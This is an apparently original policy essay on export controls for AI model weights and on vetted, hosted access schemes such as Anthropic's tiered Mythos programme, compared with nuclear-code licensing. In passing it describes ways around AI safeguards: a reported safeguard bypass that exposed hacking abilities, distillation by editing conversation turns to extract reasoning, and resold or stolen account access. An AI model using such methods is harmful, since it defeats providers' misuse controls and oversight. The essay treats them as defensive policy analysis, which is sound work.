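When someone leaked LLaMA in 2023, no US export rule was aimed at model weights, so Meta could rely only on its licence and copyright. The Commerce Department wrote such a rule in January 2025, announced four months later that it would withdraw it, and formally removed it in November 2026. China published draft controls that October. Both governments had to decide when an AI model counts as exported, since a foreign customer can use one without receiving a copy.

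### The US rule of January 2025

The U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items in numbered categories. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a category for model weights, 4E091. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology, so BIS grouped weights with designs and technical know-how rather than finished software.

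The category covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. A common estimate of training compute is

C = 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.5 × 10²³ operations. The threshold was some 180 times higher, so only a few wealthy developers would have had to think about it.

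It also applied only to closed weights, meaning those the developer had not published, as the law firm Akin Gump explained in *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025). A developer could therefore remove a model from the category by publishing its weights. BIS could hardly avoid this if it wanted to leave open models uncontrolled, but as a result, sending weights to one foreign company could need a licence even though publishing them did not.

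The licence requirement for closed models above the threshold applied worldwide, but BIS made an exception for 18 allies and partners. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a summary by the law firm Wiley, a developer could send weights without an individual licence to organisations that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in one of these countries. The group was much smaller than the list of approved destinations in Appendix A to Part 810, but it included New Zealand, which is not on that list.

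Suppose an American developer had a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and wanted to run it closer to its customers in Asia. It could have used the exception to run the model in a Japanese company's data centre in Japan, which was in the allied group, if it met the attached conditions. To use an Indian company's data centre in India, which was outside the group, it would have had to apply for a licence. It would probably have needed one even if the Indian company's data centre had been in Japan, because the exception for weights depended on where the company was headquartered.

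The rule also set security conditions for data centres. According to BIS's *Advanced compute resources*, companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule but a year to comply with three paragraphs of a supplement on data centres. These conditions matter more for weights than for most exports, because a thief who copies the file gets the whole model.

The developer might also hire a Chinese engineer in California. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce's regulations also cover deemed exports of technology. Since 4E091 classed weights as technology, letting the engineer copy them would ordinarily raise the same problem as sending them to China. Commerce would consider only the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, whereas DOE considers every citizenship.

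### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies never had to comply with any of this. On 13 May 2025, two days before the main deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, reports the administration's argument that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The rule also limited exports of AI chips to much of the world, which had drawn protests from industry and allies. Neither of the administration's reasons was specific to weights, and the control on weights never operated, so its withdrawal is poor evidence of how well it would have worked.

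The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS formally removed most of it, including category 4E091, on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement has no new category for weights. It regulates the chips that train and run models, and takes into account who uses those chips remotely.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain foreign companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a popular AI chip from 2022, scores about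 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Operators must count linked data centres together, so they cannot avoid the rule by spreading one customer's work over several sites.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS fears the chips will be diverted from there, though it exempts many American-owned buyers. DOE had added Singapore and Thailand to Appendix A within the previous 15 months, so a country can evidently be trusted with reactor codes while still raising concerns about AI chips.

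BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent companies from using computers in third countries to get around limits on shipping the hardware. A Chinese company that rents American chips in Malaysia could use them to train its own model. The rule does not stop an American developer from sending a finished model to the same company, although sanctions and bans on certain military uses may.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

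While 4E091 remained in the regulations but unenforced, Commerce controlled two models by another route. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, in any country. The order extended to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell one company that it needs a licence for a transaction that the general rules would allow.

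Researchers had reportedly found a way round the models' safeguards that gave users access to the models' full hacking abilities. Lutnick warned in his letter that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Commerce first exempted some trusted partners from the order on Mythos. It then withdrew all the controls on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*.

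BIS had previously taken the opposite view of remote use. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated running software on someone else's computer as a service, not an export, as long as the user did not receive the underlying technology or source code. Mayer Brown noted that the opinions were still on BIS's website. Congress was also considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would be unnecessary if BIS already had the power over remote use that the bill would give it.

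The Harvard Law Review essay makes a further argument from the difference between source and executable. Under the Commerce rules, giving a foreigner in the United States an executable is not an export, even though a skilled programmer might work out some of the source code from it. A person who sends questions to Fable gets still less, since neither the program nor the weights ever reach that person's computer. (DOE is stricter, and controls MCNP's executable as well as its source.)

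Commerce's best reply is distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. Distillation can transfer a good part of a model's value without its weights. But it takes many answers, so it is a better reason to limit heavy or automated use than to treat each foreigner's first question as an export.

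Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would fit existing law better, since the user plainly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter did not rely on this theory. The letter applied to the models as a whole and named no controlled item that they would help someone make.

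An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. A week later Lutnick withdrew the controls based on a new assessment of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that Commerce had lacked the authority to impose them, so developers could still receive similar letters.

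Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the June controls had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, as S&P Global (2026) reported. Part 810 requires such a review, which is one reason its applicants wait months. Commerce's procedure let it act immediately against a suspected danger, but nobody outside the department had to check its reasoning before two products became unavailable worldwide.

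### China's draft of October 2026

China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry proposed on 16 October 2026 to add 40 technologies to the country's export control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters, according to MOFCOM's notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The public could comment until 15 November.

The catalogue bans exports of prohibited technology and requires a licence to export restricted technology. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). It would do the same for agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. These criteria depend on a model's training data and whom it serves, whereas the American threshold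 depended on how much computing was used to train it. A small model trained on secret data could therefore come under the Chinese ban, although it would have fallen far below the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas. It excludes access through websites, apps, online software services and application programming interfaces (APIs, which let other companies' programs send requests to a model), according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and for Chinese companies that run their own computing centres abroad.

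A Chinese developer with a restricted model could let the staff of a Brazilian bank use it through an app without an export licence. The developer would need a licence to put a copy on the bank's own servers. It could use the simpler procedure to put the model in a Brazilian data centre that it ran itself. The bank might get the same answers in all three cases, but it would have the weights only if the copy were on its own servers.

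The draft does not cover technology that has already entered the public domain through an open-source release or an academic paper. The first release of a restricted model is itself an export, however, so the developer would need a license, and the ministry offers simpler licensing for such releases. The Chinese government could therefore intervene before publication, whereas under the American rule a developer could escape control by publishing. The many Chinese models that American companies have already downloaded would stay outside the controls.

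Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters must register each transfer of a listed technology before it happens. The requirement in MOFCOM's notice covers sales of intellectual property, licences for use abroad, and cases where a foreign party takes control of the technology's owner. The exporter reports who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. RSICC asks for much of the same information, but then decides whether to approve the request.

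DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a social media account linked to Chinese state television and cited in ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Registration therefore took them six days at most. This is encouraging for exporters, but it is little guide to how long a full licence review would take or how often the ministry would refuse.

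### How the two approaches differ from Part 810

| | Part 810 | US rule of January 2025 | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines whether a transfer needs approval | The destination and the recipient's citizenships | The model's training compute, then the recipient's headquarters | The kind of technology and the kind of transfer |
| Published material | Outside the rule | Outside the rule | Outside the rule once public; simpler licensing for a new open release |
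| Remote use | RSICC sends requests for its secure server to federal regulators | Not an export, under BIS's earlier opinions | Not covered |

A test based on headquarters suits AI developers, whose customers are mostly companies. BIS could check where a firm has its head office much more easily than RSICC can check whether an applicant has declared every passport. But the test does not screen the employee who will look after the file. One careless administrator at a Japanese data centre could still lose a model. RSICC tries to reduce this kind of risk by licensing administrators by name.

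The three systems largely agree on published material, because a licence cannot protect something that anyone may download. They differ most on remote use. Federal officials review each user of RSICC's server, whereas the American and Chinese rules for AI would have left ordinary remote use to the companies. A developer that serves millions of people could not wait for an official to approve each one, as Anthropic's shutdown in June showed.

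### Arguments for and against licensing weights

It is odd to control chips but not weights, since weights contain the result of all the computing that went into training. The United States tries to prevent Chinese companies from using a few hundred advanced chips in a third country, yet a file on a portable drive could give the same companies a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train. If the chip rules are worthwhile, it is hard to see why an American developer should be free to give those companies the trained model.

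A transfer of weights also cannot be undone. Anthropic could switch off Fable and Mythos worldwide when the government ordered it to, but not if foreign companies had held the weights. An export licence requirement makes the government decide before the transfer, while it can still prevent it. An export licence also backs the developer's own terms with criminal penalties, which Meta's licence for LLaMA lacked.

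The most serious objection to licensing is that developers of closed models already have strong commercial reasons to keep their weights secret. They rarely want to give a copy to a foreign company, so licensing would mostly regulate where they put their own servers. The greatest threats to the weights are thieves and disloyal employees, and good security would do more against them than licensing because they would not apply for a licence. A licensing rule helps mainly if it makes developers adopt protections they would otherwise have skipped, so the security conditions may have been the most useful part of the 2025 rule.

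A fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. Developers learn to get the same performance with less training compute, and distillation lets a smaller model acquire some of a larger one's abilities. BIS would have had to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally dangerous models, and each reduction would have covered more harmless ones. Testing what a model can do would be a better guide, though it takes longer and depends on the quality of the tests.

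Delay is another drawback. If licences for weights took nine months, the recent average under Part 810, a developer might release a better model before it had permission to export the first. Foreign customers could meanwhile choose an open Chinese model. Members of Congress raised the effect on American competitiveness after only one such order, in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

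These objections are strongest against a worldwide licence requirement for every large closed model. They are much weaker against requiring a licence only for copies of the few models whose tested abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, far exceed those of models people can download. Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS could set this narrower requirement by publishing technical criteria in a temporary category it keeps for newly controlled items. Developers would then know in advance which models needed a licence, unlike Anthropic in June.

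## Vetted access to hosted AI models

Export rules now leave companies to control most remote use of the AI models they run. A developer can therefore choose who may use a model's most dangerous abilities without giving anyone the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI both take applications for such access. Their schemes are much like RSICC's secure server, where approved users run MCNP without receiving a copy. No published work appears to compare nuclear code licensing with access to AI models, so the comparison here is original.

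### Shevlane's argument for structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) argues that an AI model is both information, in the form of a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool for tasks such as writing text or classifying pictures. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file.

This requires two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. The developer can enforce them through software, for example by training the model to refuse some requests, or through procedure, by vetting users. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls.

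Shevlane doubted that developers could get the same protection by publishing some information and withholding the rest. People tend to have either too little technical know-how to use a technology at all or enough to use it for anything. For example, Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the final piece of code that produced its text, because its answers were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had the complete chatbot, while other users couldn't get it to work at all. RSICC's practice of withholding MCNP's source code has a similar weakness.

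Hosting gives the developer finer control. The developer can monitor how people use the model, limit how many requests they make, block those who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful. OpenAI did some of this with GPT-3. It treated keyword extraction as generally safe, banned spam, and decided case by case on uses such as writing social media posts.

Developers can also try to protect a copy of the model on the user's own computer by using expiring licence keys, encrypting the weights, or designing the model to stop working if someone retrains it. Shevlane considered these methods less secure than hosting, and they do not let the developer see what the user is doing.

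An obvious objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in the companies that own the models. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. He also distinguished two meanings of "democratising" AI, which are giving everyone the freedom to use a model and giving everyone a say in how others use it. Open release does only the first. It also doesn't necessarily help people with less power, since an employee cannot use a workplace surveillance system on their employer. These points are a good answer to people who equate open release with democracy, but a weaker defence of hosting as companies practise it, because they depend on outside supervision that may not exist.

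### One model, released as Fable and Mythos

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, so anyone may use it. Organisations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which costs the same per token but has fewer restrictions on such work.

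The safeguards include classifiers, programs that detect and block risky requests. Users of the previous version, Fable 5.1, could look for flaws in software but not develop exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that requests for exploits went to one of the company's less capable Opus models instead.

The safeguards make little difference to most users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent on a test of scientific computing and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent, and it attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. But the average score does not show how heavily the safeguards burden a few professions. In August 2026 Anthropic was still blocking all professional questions about biology and drug development on Fable.

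Anthropic widened access to Mythos in stages. In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, it gave an early version to a small group of organisations that protect critical software, and it later added about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Anthropic says in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that it wanted to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. It at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. In October it opened Mythos to security professionals who passed its checks. The staged release lasted about six months, compared with about a week for LLaMA. Anthropic could control the pace because no participant held the weights.

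### Who may apply for Mythos, and what Anthropic checks

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access for security work. The conditions below come from the company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
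| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but longer at present | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

All three levels include Mythos, so an independent researcher can get it by qualifying for Defense Access.

Suppose a two-year-old firm with six employees tests banks' computer systems by attacking them with permission, and needs Red Team Access. If the firm belonged to a recognised industry body or had recently been credited with discovering a software flaw, that might be enough evidence. Otherwise it must show that it has been registered for at least a year, publicly offers testing services, and employs at least two testers with professional certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference, contract or test report, with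 confidential details removed.

The person applying must prove their identity. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says applicants need an original passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Photocopies and student cards are not accepted. Persona, an outside company, holds the images, and Anthropic can consult them when necessary, for example during an appeal.

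The firm must also state that it has certain protections, including background checks, company-controlled devices and logins that resist phishing. Anthropic can enforce some of these through its own software. A workspace (a group of users within an account) stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements, and if the firm exceeds its limit on users, all its workspaces lose the special access. But Anthropic has to take the firm's word for the background checks, much as RSICC takes a cluster operator's word that it has removed the source code.

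Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. To test a bank's systems, the firm needs a second approval for a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and the bank receives only work they have reviewed. Anthropic also accepts applications for some defensive products whose users cannot direct the model or see its raw output. It does not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, because those customers would have almost the same access as the firm without being vetted.

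Applicants to the programme must be somewhere Anthropic offers its models, but the published rules do not mention citizenship, ownership or a list of excluded countries. This omission is notable given that Anthropic could obey the June 2026 export order only by shutting off two models for everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls to check users' nationality.

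The new identity checks would only partly solve that problem. A passport shows citizenship, but many driving licences do not. An approved organisation can also add users without a new application. At the two higher levels, these users must belong to the team named in the application, but an in-house team gives only its name, leader and approximate size. Anthropic may therefore not know who all the users are, let alone their nationalities.

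### What Anthropic records, and how access ends

By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' prompts and responses for 30 days to look for misuse. People may review conversations that automatic checks have flagged. A month is long enough to detect misuse as it happens, but many victims discover a break-in later, when the record linking the attack to an account could be gone.

Customers who already had an agreement that Anthropic would keep none of their data can use Mythos 5.2 on the same terms. Anthropic is also introducing a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which automatic checks continue but the customer stores the data. The customer also carries out any human review, unless the parties agree otherwise. This system protects trade secrets better than RSICC's server does. It works well if an outsider has stolen an employee's login, because the employer will want to know about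 it, but badly if the employer is the one misusing the model.

Vetted users still face limits. Fintable (2026) published an approval notice from September, before the three levels existed. According to the notice, the safeguards would still block ransomware, mass data theft, and systems for controlling hacked computers, and might sometimes block legitimate work. The current rules prohibit extortion, election interference, and physical damage at every level.

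Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Users who lose their accounts can appeal to Anthropic's own safeguards team. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days. Shevlane's concern about accountability applies here because one company writes the rules, judges applicants and hears appeals, except at the highest level, where the US government takes part.

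When an employee leaves, the firm has to remove their access, just as a university has to close a former student's account on its cluster. Only past results remain on the employee's computer, whereas a former MCNP user may still have the whole program.

### Access to models for biology

OpenAI asks applicants to its biology scheme for much the same information: a verifiable identity, an affiliation with an organisation, authority to apply on its behalf, and an account of the proposed use. Like RSICC, it warns that incomplete or misleading answers may delay or prevent approval. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted version of its services.

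Checking the institution makes sense in biology, where dangerous work usually needs a laboratory as well as advice. A university's biosafety committee can question an experiment before it begins. But the requirement could exclude a capable researcher at a small institute that has no contract with OpenAI.

Anthropic developed its own Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Participants use Mythos with safeguards designed for professional research, while the model's other safeguards stay in place. Approval for security work does not extend to biology work.

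Many specialised biological models are already open to everyone. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 free tools for designing and folding proteins and asked it for molecules that would bind to 12 targets. Nearly half its designs worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10 to 15 per cent. Vetting therefore limits only who gets expert help with these tools. Szuhsiung Ho's Chinese client similarly had its own reactor codes and paid Americans for their expertise.

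Shevlane proposed a shared host for models that developers have not yet released. A central organisation would run models from many developers, employ experts to decide who could use which abilities, and monitor compliance. He intended it for groups that could not afford to run such a service themselves, including academic laboratories, so it would suit biological models well. RSICC already plays a similar role for other laboratories' nuclear codes. A shared host would also separate decisions about access from the developer's interest in sales. However, holding many valuable models in one place would make it an attractive target for thieves.

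### How the schemes differ from RSICC's server

| | RSICC's secure server | Anthropic's cybersecurity programme |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Some citizens of countries outside Appendix A | Security professionals |
| Evidence of identity | Institutional addresses and a PIN the user chose | Photo identification, and registration details for an organisation |
| Citizenship | Determines who needs the server | Not among the published criteria |
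| Purpose | One person's end-use statement | A description of the team's work |
| Automatic limits | Text input only | Safeguards that block prohibited activities |
| Records | RSICC keeps all input and output files | 30 days by default, with exceptions |
| New versions | A new request for each, under RSICC's general rule | Approval extends to new models |
| Price | $1,750 for those who pay | The ordinary price of use |

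RSICC's most trusted users receive the program itself and use it unobserved. Anthropic doesn't give its vetted customers the model weights, and vetting determines which safeguards apply to them. Even a firm trusted to attack a power grid's computers uses the model through a service that Anthropic can switch off.

RSICC also bases important decisions on citizenship without asking for a passport, whereas Anthropic examines identity documents but says it uses them only to confirm who people are. RSICC could adopt Anthropic's document check without changing its own policy. The check would catch some of the applicants who now hide a second identity, but it would not reveal a second citizenship that an applicant chose not to mention.

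RSICC's rule on versions is stricter than Anthropic's. An organisation approved for Mythos 5.1 in October could use Mythos 5.2 the following month without applying again, although the newer model scored 76.3 per cent on one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests and the older one 61.7 per cent. Under RSICC's rule, that increase would have prompted a new review. Anthropic has less need for one because it can withdraw access later. But an attack may take only hours, so a short check before users receive a much more capable model would still be worthwhile.

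### Resold accounts and copied abilities

Unapproved people can still use a model whose weights stay on the provider's machines. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted that attackers were using illicitly resold access to AI models. A reseller can pass an identity check honestly and then let others use the account, or sell access stolen from someone else. The provider sees a verified customer and has to work out from the requests that someone else is using the account.

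Reselling account access does less lasting damage than leaking weights. When Anthropic closes a resold account, all the reseller's customers lose access to the model at once, though they keep the outputs they already have. Meta could not cut off people who had copies of LLaMA's weights. Fable would still block a buyer's requests for exploits, so a Mythos account should sell for more and deserves closer monitoring.

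Anthropic's rules on API keys address theft. An API key is a string of characters that lets a program use an account, and anyone who copies the key can use the account too. Organisations with Defense Access must replace their keys at least every seven days, so a stolen key works for a week at most. From 15 December 2026 they may no longer use long-lived keys. These rules would not stop a dishonest customer from handing out new credentials as the old ones expire.

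Distillation, which copies a model's abilities, is harder to reverse. Anthropic says that people often do it on an industrial scale, with thousands of fake accounts, and that they can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. It has blocked one method, in which distillers edited earlier parts of a conversation to extract Claude's record of its thinking. Identity checks also make it harder to create thousands of fake Mythos accounts. But a single real organisation with access to Mythos could collect answers that Fable would refuse to give, and the limits on the number of users do not restrict how many requests each one makes. A quota on requests, which Shevlane suggests, would help, but it would somewhat hinder firms that need to scan large programs.

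### Research that needs the weights

Some researchers need more than a model's answers. Interpretability researchers study how a model works internally by examining its activations, the numbers its layers pass to one another as it processes text. Others retrain a model to see whether this removes its safeguards. Researchers who want to repeat an old experiment exactly need the same version of the model, which the provider may have retired.

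Shevlane proposed several ways to allow such work without letting researchers download the model. Researchers could write a program that performs the analysis and send it to the developer, who would run it on the model and return the results. Approved researchers could get deeper access through the hosted service, on condition that they did not share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. Developers could also let people retrain a hosted model after vetting the proposed changes. He thought governments might require developers to give outsiders some minimum access for interpretability tests.

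The host would have to limit how much data left its machines. The largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a researcher who could export 10 megabytes a day would need 13,000 days, or nearly 36 years, to copy it. But the same limit would severely restrict honest research. The model has 80 layers, each of which produces 8,192 numbers per token, so the activations for one token take up about 1.3 megabytes. A researcher could export those for only seven tokens a day.

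The analysis therefore has to run where the model is hosted, and only a summary can leave. This is possible for a well-defined test, such as whether a particular pattern of activations appears when the model gives false answers. It is much less convenient for exploration, where researchers do not know in advance what they are looking for. ITER's engineers had the same difficulty when Oak Ridge's staff ran MCNP for them. Direct access to a hosted workspace would be faster, but the workspace would have to run the researchers' own programs, which RSICC's server does not allow.

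A developer that runs the analysis also learns what its critics are investigating, and could delay a test that might embarrass it. An independent host would reduce this conflict of interest. Researchers who do not need the newest model can avoid the conflict by downloading an open one, as LLaMA's first users did, but their findings may not apply to the restricted models that cause the most concern.
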